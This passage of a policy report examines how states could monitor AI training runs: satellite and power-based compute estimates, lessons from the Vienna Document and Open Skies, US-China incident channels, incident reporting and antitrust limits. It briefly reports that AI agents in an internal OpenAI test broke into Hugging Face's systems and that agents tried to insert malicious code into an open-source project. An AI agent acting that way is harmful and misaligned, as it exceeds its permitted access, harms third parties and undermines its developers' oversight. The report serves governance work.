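To get from power to chips, an analyst needs to know how much electricity each chip and its supporting equipment use. For Colossus 2, this figure is available from a stock-market filing by SpaceX. The site's first group of about 110,000 Nvidia chips needed about 210 megawatts for its servers, or 1.91 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 2.18 kilowatts. Its estimate of the site's IT power in September 2026 was 946 megawatts, so:

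number of chips ≈ 946,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.18 kilowatts ≈ 434,000

Each of these chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s, according to Epoch AI's figures, so the site has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The table applies the error factor of 1.4 in both directions. The last two rows assume that every chip works on one training run at 40 per cent utilisation, using 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use. The site would do half as much training in the same time with 16-bit numbers, which the earlier examples used.

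| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 676 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| Chips | 310,000 | 434,000 | 607,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 0.8 million | 1.1 million | 1.5 million |
| Training compute in 90 days | 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | 19 days | 13 days | 10 days |

For Colossus 2 this calculation is partly circular. Epoch AI arrived at 946 megawatts by adding the same 14 per cent to about 830 megawatts of server power, a figure based on the filing. The images provide a separate check. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts, enough for 390,000 chips, and the power equipment about 900 megawatts. These estimates agree fairly well with the filing, but an analyst without it would also have had to guess the type of chip.

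A wrong guess about the type of chip can distort an estimate of a site's computing capacity more than an error in the power estimate. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives its IT power as 170 megawatts and its capacity as 81,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who assumed that it held the same chips as Colossus 2 would get about 200,000, two and a half times as many. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's power from 184 megawatts to 170 and its count of the main Ascend chip from 118,000 to about 105,000.

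Estimates like these are good enough to decide whether a site needs to be in a register. Even at the low estimate, the owner of Colossus 2 could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in under three weeks. But the estimates are too rough to confirm a declaration in detail. If the owner declared 350,000 chips and hid the other 84,000, the declaration would be well within the error range, but the hidden chips would equal about 210,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the cluster in the earlier example of a run large enough to warrant observers.

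### How much of the world's capacity outsiders can see

Epoch AI's public tracker covered just over a dozen sites when it launched in November 2025. It now covers 99, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Most are in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the 99 sites held 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The interval is wide because nobody knows the world total exactly.

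The largest data centers are easy to rank, but estimates of their capacity quickly become outdated. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated on 6 November, ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first with 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second with 946. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, returning it to first place. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate it more than triples in a year, so observations from a single annual flight over each country would be badly outdated before the next flight.

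The comparison between countries is the most useful result for a transparency regime. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report that put Horinger's capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. An American official worried that China was about to overtake the United States might find that reassuring, if Horinger was typical and Epoch AI had not missed a larger Chinese site.

A missed site could still be large enough for a large training run. Epoch AI mainly tracks sites that will have at least 100 megawatts of IT power, and it finds smaller ones harder to spot. But with chips like those at Colossus 2, the hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 86 megawatts. Some larger buildings are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

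Images also give little evidence of who is using the chips. For Google's site in Omaha, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the owner and Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as speculative. Outsiders know from announcements, not satellite images, that Anthropic, the software company Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2. If the three share the chips, none of them can carry out a run as large as the table suggests.

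A photograph also cannot show whether the chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or doing nothing. Epoch AI estimates average power consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellites were of limited use for tracking computing power, because the type and number of chips and the power they used were all difficult to determine. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that images cannot reveal the hardware indoors, but supports using them to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. Images can show that a country has built enough capacity for a very large run, but finding out whether the run is taking place requires access to the site or its data.

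### What an agreement could add

Anyone can already buy pictures of a rival's data centres, so a treaty that only permitted states to take them would achieve little. A treaty could achieve more by making the pictures equally informative for both sides. Much of what Epoch AI knows about American sites comes from building and air-quality permits, which local governments often put online. Its estimates are less certain where such documents are missing. China can therefore learn more about American data centres from public sources than the United States can learn about Chinese ones. An agreement could require each government to supply the site plan, cooling type and power capacity of every registered data centre, which other states could then compare with the images.

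An agreement could also forbid operators from hiding cooling equipment or disguising a data centre. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar rule in 1972, when they agreed not to use deliberate concealment to hinder each other's checks by satellite and other national technical means.

Heat measurements would help to show whether a site was active. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this would probably be enough to see useful differences between buildings and equipment, but its study did not test this. The Open Skies limit of 50 centimetres is seven times finer, so aircraft might show which cooling units were running. However, flights are announced three days in advance, so an operator can pause a training run for an hour while the aircraft passes.

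A continuous electricity meter would be harder to avoid. States could certify the meter together, as Open Skies members certify cameras, and seal it where power enters the building. A meter on the public grid could miss other sources, such as the gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi that supply power to Colossus 2. If the owner declared that half of the site's 434,000 chips were idle while the computing equipment drew 800 megawatts for weeks, other states would know that something was wrong. Batteries at the site could hide changes lasting minutes or perhaps hours, but not weeks of heavy use. Meter readings still would not show whether the chips were being used for training or for serving customers.

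Some operators could go further and publish telemetry, the readings that chips already take of their own power use, temperature and speed. Publicly funded research clusters would be good first candidates because they have fewer commercial secrets. They could label each recording as training, answering queries or other work, so that researchers in different countries could test their detection programs on the same data. The recordings would be useful because they would give states an agreed picture of ordinary training before they argue about a suspicious case. They would not expose a dishonest operator, who controls the reporting software and could replay an old recording.

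States would also need a shared archive. Other states could doubt a picture that only one government holds, just as they could doubt a secret satellite image, and a commercial supplier may stop selling images of a sensitive area. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has a team that analyses satellite images for nuclear checks, and a similar team could buy the images, record their origin and give every member the same files. The cost would be small. The Federation of American Scientists says that a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, weekly images of all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list would cost about $5 million a year, while Colossus 2 alone cost an estimated $36 billion to build and equip.

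## Alerts and consultation about unusual activity

A satellite image may show that a data centre has suddenly grown, but not why. European states face the same problem with troops, and the Vienna Document's chapter on risk reduction lets a state that sees an unexplained movement demand an explanation. Under the OSCE's 1999 text, this applies to unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant activities outside the forces' normal peacetime locations. The chapter sets no minimum number of troops or tanks, so a state can ask about a force that its neighbour considers too small to announce.

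The request must give the reason for the concern and, as far as possible, the type and place of the activity. The other state has 48 hours to answer the questions and add any other information that would help explain the activity. Every participating state receives both the request and the reply.

If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the worried state can call a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours. The state that chairs the OSCE presides and sends everyone a report. Either side can also call a meeting of all participating states, again within 48 hours, which may recommend that the activity stop. A dispute that goes through all three stages without delay reaches every government in the OSCE within six days.

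A state can try to calm its neighbours sooner by inviting them to visit the area. It decides how many visitors may come and pays their costs inside the country. The invitation doesn't affect anyone's right to demand an explanation.

A separate rule covers hazardous military incidents, such as a missile that lands on the wrong side of a border. Each state names a contact point for such incidents. The state whose forces are involved should quickly tell the others what it knows, and any affected state can ask for more. The text requires a "prompt response" to these requests but gives no deadline in hours.

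### Ukraine's request of February 2022

On 11 February 2022, while Russian forces were massing near its border, Ukraine asked Russia to explain its military activities there and in occupied Crimea. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, Russia did not respond within 48 hours. On 13 February, Ukraine requested an emergency meeting, which had to be held by 15 February under the rules. Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February.

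The procedure was fast enough for all the participating states to have met by 17 February, a week before the invasion, even if each stage had taken the full 48 hours. But it could not make Russia answer or withdraw its troops. When Russia missed the deadline, Ukraine had a dated breach of the rules that it could show to every other government. The breach was weaker evidence of Russia's intentions, since a state that only wanted to frighten its neighbour might also have refused to answer.

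A state can also reply on time but explain very little. In a separate dispute, Belarus answered concerns about an exercise by saying it was below the reporting threshold, a response Estonian officials called "insufficient". Around 2016, according to another version of *Vienna Document*, states had discussed strengthening the risk-reduction chapter and introducing independent fact-finding missions. Such a mission could have checked Belarus's answer on site. In December 2020, 43 states were still calling for an update to the Vienna Document.

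### A right to ask about computing power

For AI, a state could have the right to ask about a sudden build-up of chips or a suspected but unannounced training run. An "unscheduled" activity would be one missing from the calendar and the notices. Chips outside the registered data centres would correspond to troops outside their normal locations.

Suppose a country has registered a data centre with 30 megawatts of ordinary servers. Commercial satellite images then show that, over four months, the site has added enough cooling equipment to bring its total capacity to 150 megawatts. If the extra 120 megawatts powered chips like those at Colossus 2, the site would have gained about 140,000 H100-equivalents. These could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks. Another state could send the country the images and ask which chips the building holds, who uses them and whether a notifiable run is planned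 or under way.

A government could probably find out within 48 hours who operates the site and whether the operator admits to a large run. It would need longer to collect and check the company's figures. The US Commerce Department's draft rule gave companies seven days to clarify an answer, so an AI regime could require a first reply within 48 hours and the figures within a week. In that week, a cluster of one million H100-equivalents would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The operator should therefore have to keep its logs and checkpoints from the moment the request arrives, so that inspectors can check the work later.

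The dispute with Belarus suggests another rule. If a developer says its run is below the threshold, it should have to state the planned compute and how it calculated the figure. Otherwise the reply would only repeat the claim that the other state doubts.

Companies might object that a rival government could use these requests to learn about their projects. The Vienna Document sets no quota for requests, but it requires a state to send its reasons to all participating states, so others would notice a habit of groundless questions. An AI regime could also limit replies to the facts that a brief notice would contain. However, a state that learned of a hidden site from a spy may prefer to say nothing rather than give its reasons, though a commercial satellite image would be easier to share.

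Sometimes a visit would be quicker than an exchange of letters. Visitors could confirm in an hour that a suspicious building was a cold-storage warehouse, but if it was full of AI chips, a tour alone would not settle the question.

### A duty to warn of accidents

A right to ask about unusual activity only helps a state that has noticed the activity. When an AI system causes an accident, its developer may be the only one who knows the cause, so the developer's side should send the first message.

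| | Question about unusual activity | Warning of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The worried state | The state where the accident began |
| What that state knows | Signs visible from outside | At least part of the cause |
| Vienna Document deadline | 48 hours for the reply | None in hours |
| Main reason to stay silent | To hide a project | To avoid embarrassment, lawsuits or exposing a weakness |
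| How others notice the silence | The deadline passes | They may not notice at all |

An accident in July 2026 shows why the warning matters. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents, which had behaved in unanticipated ways during an internal test. The agents were built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one.

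Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead. Chinese officials might have traced the attack to American computers and waited five days for a public explanation. According to a text from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, states could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. An American warning in the first few hours would have given Chinese officials another explanation and could have helped the bank stop the attack.

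A government could also send a false warning to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. A warning would be more believable if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything and included details that helped shut the agents out. The victim would still have reason for doubt, so it would also need the right to ask questions. It would need the same right if it found the intrusion first and had to work out whose model was responsible.

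States would have to agree on which accidents to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition covers near misses as well as events that caused real-world harm.

That definition is too broad for urgent alerts between governments. If every failed attempt by an agent to leave its test environment triggered an alert, officials would soon stop treating alerts as urgent. States could reserve urgent alerts for the theft of a very powerful model and for AI systems that have reached, or are likely to reach, computers in another country. They could discuss near misses at regular meetings.

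### The American and Chinese incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for such warnings. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal did not include chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

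Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and the two governments announced the results on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese version.

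The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The memorandum covers military crises, whatever their cause, while the AI channel could also cover an accident at a private company.

Some commentators compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for, or what each side would tell the other.

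Bessent described the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The governments would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Bessent also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep the technology under human control.

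A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced little more detail. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as calling for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The article mentions neither the incident channel nor the round of talks due that month. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

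On 20 November, Bessent announced a more specific commitment. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In the same interview, described in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. An official with that view might well doubt a Chinese message that blamed a cyberattack on an accident.

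Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the military commitment would work. Ng (2026) reported, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

None of these public statements covers planned training runs. The talks on testing come closest, but they concern models that are nearly ready for release. The statements also don't give either side the right to an answer within a fixed time, which the Vienna Document provides. If the channel begins to work, the governments could add that right without setting up anything new, since the same officials could handle questions about a suspicious data centre. Advance notices of large runs could also go through the channel.

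The harder task is making sure officials can act on a message. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise further action. Without such agencies, an official who received an alert might not know whether it was serious or whom to contact.

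Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body that would develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for alerts and review incidents. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. They model the body on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

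Reviewing past incidents would be especially useful for AI. After an accident like the one at Hugging Face, the first alert would probably be incomplete, because the developer would still be working out what its agents had done. A later meeting could establish the cause and whether the alert had been accurate, which would help officials decide how far to trust the next alert.

### What companies must report at home

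A government can only warn others about an accident it knows about, so it depends on reports from developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission without undue delay. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

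A fifteen-day reporting deadline is far too long for an international alert. A developer that discovered an accident on 16 July could have waited until 31 July to report it, ten days after OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face. California would then have to pass the report to the federal government before Washington could warn Beijing.

The Hugging Face break-in did not meet California's reporting threshold, according to officials cited in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Several of the incident categories in the state's SB 53 apply only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

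According to GovAI, AI agents had also tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The public learned about the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies the agents had attacked. GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps in the existing reporting duties, which did not reliably reveal the incidents.

GovAI wants reporting duties to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would cover accidents with unreleased models like the one in the Hugging Face case, possibly long before the developer planned to offer them to customers. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and better ways to identify the agent responsible. Identifying the agent would help the victim's government decide which country to ask through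 an international channel.

Congress has considered a national reporting duty. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from July 2026, describes a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes incident reporting, independent audits and emergency powers. The bill would also override state laws in three areas. A single federal duty would suit the channel with China better than separate state duties if companies had to report within hours and the threshold covered accidents that caused no deaths or injuries.

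Developers will still be reluctant to report their own failures. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which would protect companies from some penalties if they reported early and candidly. This protection might not be enough if a company expected its report to reach a foreign government, since the details could help a rival or support a lawsuit abroad. The company's own government could keep the full report and send only what the other country needed to protect itself: which systems were at risk, whether the agents were still active and how to block them.

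## How the European regimes held up

In quiet years, European states used their transparency measures often. They averaged about 135 Vienna Document visits and 85 Open Skies flights a year. Watson also cites a total of more than 5,000 on-site inspections under the CFE Treaty.

Advance notice of exercises declined much earlier than the visits did. After the Cold War, governments cut defence budgets, prepared their armies for missions abroad and held more computer-assisted exercises for commanders (Graef 2025, *From crisis to strategy*). Few exercises still reached the threshold of 9,000 troops, so notices fell sharply. Between 2005 and 2022, most notices were either voluntary or followed a 2012 decision that a state without a notifiable exercise should announce one major exercise below the threshold.

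### Crises before 2014

Austria and Italy were the first states to use the procedure for questioning unusual military activity. In 1991 they asked Yugoslavia about its forces near their borders, and Yugoslavia replied that the fighting in Slovenia was an internal matter. Schmidt, in *The Link between Conventional Arms Control and Crisis Management*, counts seven uses of the procedure before the 2008 war in Georgia. Most of the replies did not satisfy the states that asked.

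Inspections were more useful. In 1999, before NATO's war over Kosovo, Russia and Belarus coordinated their inspections to check what NATO members were preparing. NATO let the inspectors in, although American forces at first worried that the inspections would limit their freedom to act.

In 2008, an Open Skies flight in April and a CFE inspection in June found signs of unusual military preparations in Georgia. According to Schmidt, nobody took the signs seriously. Governments did not act on them, and war broke out in August. A worrying notice of a training run could also be ignored if no official had the job of assessing it.

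### The visits to Ukraine and Russia in 2014

In early March 2014, as Russia was taking control of Crimea, Ukraine invited other states to send observers under a part of the Vienna Document that no state had used before, according to Shakirov. The OSCE (2015) reported that 30 states sent 56 unarmed military and civilian staff. They tried several times to enter Crimea, but unidentified armed men kept them out. The observers said they could not dispel concerns about military activity there.

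Smaller teams followed. The table combines Shakirov's figures for the Vienna Document with the flight counts for Ukraine and Western states in Richter's *Rüstungskontrolle und militärische Transparenz im Ukraine-Konflikt* (2014).

| | In Ukraine | In Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document verification by the end of October 2014 | 19 activities by 27 states | 5 activities by 11 states |
| Inspections and evaluation visits a state had to accept in a year | 5 | 5 |
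| Open Skies flights, March to early September 2014 | 9 | 25 |
| Open Skies flights a state had to accept in a year | 12 | 42 |

Ukraine received more ground visits than Russia because it invited extra inspections under the document's chapter on regional measures. The visiting states paid for these inspections. The OSCE lists 12 verification activities in Ukraine between May and mid-November, 11 of them under that chapter. Russia kept to the rules but, according to Richter, did not agree to any voluntary measures that would have revealed more about its troop movements.

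By the end of March, other states had used all three of the inspections they could demand in Russia that year. Latvia had inspected the Russian area next to its border and Switzerland had inspected training grounds near Moscow, which left one inspection for Ukraine to use on the Russian side of its border. By June 2015, after a new quota had begun, the OSCE counted 25 verification activities in Ukraine and 11 in Russia.

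According to Schmidt, the inspections indicated that large Russian manoeuvres outside the conflict area were not directed against other countries. This would have mattered to governments that feared a wider war. The Open Skies flights also showed the larger military situation, since a typical flight passed over 30 to 50 military sites.

But the visits revealed little about the most dangerous areas. Crimea remained closed. On 25 April, armed men captured a German-led inspection team near Sloviansk in eastern Ukraine. The separatists, who suspected that inspectors would spy on their forces for the Ukrainian government, held the team until 3 May. Regular inspections in the area soon stopped. In July, Russia declared a danger zone for Open Skies flights in a 40-kilometre-wide strip along its border with the conflict area.

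The rules were also a poor fit for this kind of war. The data exchange covers regular combat units, but the fighting involved militias, volunteer battalions and special forces that operated in secret. A 48-hour inspection was too short to follow a build-up over several weeks. Experts needed up to three weeks to evaluate pictures from an Open Skies flight. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Conventional Arms Control in Europe* notes that NATO, Moscow and the media kept giving very different figures for the Russian forces near Ukraine.

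### The deadlock over updates

In 2011, the OSCE expected to keep improving the Vienna Document. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* presented that year's version as the end of an 11-year deadlock and said about 18 further proposals were under discussion, including larger inspection quotas and lower thresholds, since the existing ones dated from 1992. According to Graef, delegations have proposed more than 100 amendments since 2011 but have adopted only four minor ones. All four date from 2012 and 2013, and Russia proposed two of them.

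Russia and the NATO countries both wanted to modernise the document, but never at the same time, as the Arms Control Association points out. Russia made several proposals before 2014, but the United States and its allies showed little interest, mainly because Russia had suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007. It had done so after NATO members refused to ratify an updated version of that treaty. The United States wanted Russia to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova first.

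After Russia seized Crimea, NATO members became the ones asking for an update because they wanted to know more about Russian exercises. Russia withdrew its own proposals and refused to negotiate while NATO was trying to contain it.

The dispute over the CFE Treaty also limited what inspectors could see in 2014. Schmidt estimates that the updated treaty would have allowed 30 more inspections a year in Russia, ten times the Vienna Document's quota.

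### The withdrawals from Open Skies

Most Open Skies flights went ahead as planned, but members argued for years about two small areas. One was the border between Russia and the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty bars flights within ten kilometres of a non-member's border, and Russia applied this rule to the two regions because it regards them as independent states. Most countries regard them as part of Georgia. Georgia responded in 2012 by suspending Russian flights over its territory.

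The other area was Kaliningrad, Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. After a Polish flight disrupted air traffic there in 2014, Russia limited observation flights over the area to 500 kilometres. Watson found nothing in the treaty that permitted this. Russia relaxed the limit for an American, Estonian and Lithuanian flight in February 2020.

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited the restrictions and Russia's refusal to allow a flight over a military exercise in September 2019. He also said Russia appeared to be using the pictures to help target infrastructure in the United States and Europe. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020.

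Russia announced in January 2021 that it would leave too. Its foreign ministry argued that the American withdrawal had upset the balance of the treaty, since Russia could no longer fly over the United States while America's allies could still fly over Russia. Russia had asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share their pictures with the United States, and was not satisfied with their answers. It left on 18 December 2021.

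Negotiators could probably have settled the original disputes. Watson describes a possible trade in which members would agree on a distance limit for Kaliningrad and the United States would lift its restrictions over Alaska and Hawaii. For Georgia, members could have defined the flight area by coordinates without saying which country it belonged to. But by 2020, neither the United States nor Russia had much political reason to compromise.

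### What still works

Russia suspended Vienna Document inspections in January 2022, citing the pandemic, and invaded Ukraine a month later. The German Federal Foreign Office dates Russia's permanent retreat from the document to March 2022. After the invasion, Ukraine said it would no longer supply reports. Other states then stopped exchanging information with Russia and Belarus through the OSCE's communications network, according to *Die OSZE als Gradmesser multilateraler Sicherheit* (Douglas 2025).

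By March 2025, neither Russia nor Ukraine was taking part in the annual data exchange. Russia also did not report to a separate OSCE exchange on forces worldwide in 2025, though 44 of the 57 participating states did. It has not answered the OSCE's yearly questionnaire on the democratic control of armed forces since 2024.

Belarus has kept more contact. It sent officials to Vienna Document training courses in Kazakhstan after 2022 and invited observers to the Zapad exercise in 2025. It still answers the questionnaire, though Douglas considers its answers detached from reality. But it suspended the CFE Treaty in May 2024.

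Most other states still carry out the Vienna Document. In December 2025, Douglas reported that inspections, evaluation visits or joint training took place every week. Some NATO members near Russia still submitted their data but withheld sensitive details from certain states. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which have fought each other repeatedly, only partly applied the document.

The German Federal Foreign Office described a similar situation in its disarmament report for 2025, written in early 2026. Germany carried out one inspection under the quota and 14 additional measures with ten partner states, and joined 12 Open Skies observation and training flights. Russia was still obstructing business in the OSCE's military forum, so other states met informally in small groups without Russia or Belarus. The remaining activity therefore mostly involves states that have little reason to fear one another.

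### Do such measures work only in fair weather?

The Swedish researcher Johan Engvall, whom Shakirov quotes, called the Vienna Document a "fair-weather" tool, too weak for a severe crisis. Much of its history supports him. States inspected one another most freely when relations were good, and Russia stopped inspections just before its largest attack. Schmidt found no case in which the existing regimes had prevented the use of force.

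The western Balkans are a partial exception. After the 1995 Dayton peace agreement, former enemies in Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia accepted inspections of their forces and limits on their weapons. Outside powers imposed these arrangements, but the states now run the arms control agreement themselves. Such measures can therefore work between states that have recently fought each other, at least when stronger powers insist on them at the start.

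Other writers judge the regimes by whether they give warning. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, accepts that the regimes cannot stop a state that wants war, but argues that the Vienna Document served as an early-warning mechanism in February 2022. The clearest example is Russia's failure to answer Ukraine's request that month. But American officials, relying on intelligence, had already been warning of a possible invasion for months, so Russia's silence mostly confirmed what they suspected.

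A refusal is also hard to interpret because states refuse for many reasons. Many states had stopped hosting inspections during the pandemic, which made Russia's excuse in January 2022 more plausible. Ukraine mostly repeated old figures in its data report at the end of 2014, possibly to hide its strength from Russian and separatist forces. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty without planning to attack anyone.

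A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of an attack in a tense year is 5 per cent. A state that plans to attack refuses inspections 80 per cent of the time, and a state that does not refuses 20 per cent of the time. After a refusal, the chance of an attack is:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17 per cent

If peaceful states refused only 5 per cent of the time, the same refusal would raise the chance to 46 per cent. Routine compliance in calm years is therefore valuable even if the visits find nothing, because it makes a later refusal more informative.

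Military advisers who carry out the measures told Douglas that the exchanges were a useful fallback when political talks were stuck. They worried that experienced inspectors were leaving and that their successors had never seen the system work normally. These advisers have an interest in keeping the system, but their concern is reasonable, since a ceasefire in Ukraine would probably need people who know how to check troop withdrawals. Lüdeking (2015), in *Military Confidence-Building and Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, credited the OSCE's instruments with a central role in establishing the facts in 2014.

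Counting inspections cannot settle the argument. If an inspection calms a government that might have mobilised its army, nobody can prove that there would otherwise have been a war. States also carry out more inspections when they get on well, so a peaceful year with many inspections does not show that the inspections kept the peace. Armies were holding smaller exercises, which could explain the fall in notices without any state having evaded the rules.

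### Lessons for a regime on training runs

The 2012 decision on smaller exercises would be easy to copy for training runs. If no run in a country reached the threshold in a given year, its government could announce the largest one anyway. Officials would stay in practice, and other states would have a recent notice to compare with the next one. Other states would also still get some information if developers learned to train powerful models with less compute than the threshold.

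To avoid a deadlock over updates, a regime could let a new threshold take effect after 90 days unless a third of the members objected. But a state that lost such a vote might leave, and a regime without the United States or China would have little value. As a compromise, the regime could require consensus only for new duties, such as admitting inspectors, and adjust the threshold by a formula agreed in advance.

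The Vienna Document has no formal penalty for a state that stops reporting. Since 2022, other states have responded by withholding their own data from Russia, but this only hurts a government that still wants the data. An AI agreement could give a state an automatic right to an extra inspection when another state doesn't answer its question. Russia would surely have ignored such a rule after the 2022 invasion. But in the spring of 2014 it was still following the rules and refusing only voluntary measures, so this right might have brought more inspectors to the Ukrainian border.

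Better rules would not protect the regime from a general breakdown in relations. In March 2014, Russia accepted a voluntary Open Skies flight by Ukraine, but after the NATO-Russia Council was suspended in April, Russia refused any more such flights. The United States and China could promise to keep sending notices during disputes over trade or Taiwan, and could leave the work to technical staff who meet regularly. Each would still need its own satellites and intelligence to monitor the other's data centres if the notices stopped.

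## Secrecy, rivalry and who would take part

A government can promise to announce a military exercise because it commands the army. Most large training runs belong to companies, so a government would have to learn about a run from the company before announcing it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected international rules to apply to only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. That number is manageable, but these companies compete with each other and guard their plans closely.

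### Three paths for a notice

| Path | What it needs in law | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Company to its own government | A law or order that compels the notice and protects the data | Other states learn nothing |
| Government to government | A political promise, and authority to collect the data and send it abroad | The receiving state must trust the sender's summary |
| Company to company | No new duty, but protection from competition law | Competitors may appear to be coordinating their output |

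The EU already uses the first approach, while the United States has had no regular federal requirement of this kind since President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order.

Governments could take the second path quickly. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) points out that a US administration can adopt confidence-building measures without Congress. But if American companies reported their runs only voluntarily, Washington could forward every notice it received and still leave out the largest run.

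In the United States, companies' lawyers would probably advise against the third path, although it looks simplest because companies know their own plans and could write to one another immediately.

### The antitrust suit of September 2026

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts could treat a joint pause in training this way, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

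An exchange of notices is not a pause, so a court would be more likely to apply the rule of reason to it. But the notices could become evidence in a case about a pause. Felstead points out that the notification duties, checks and penalties for cheating that make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. If one company announced a run for March and two competitors then postponed theirs, a plaintiff would ask whether the notices had helped them coordinate.

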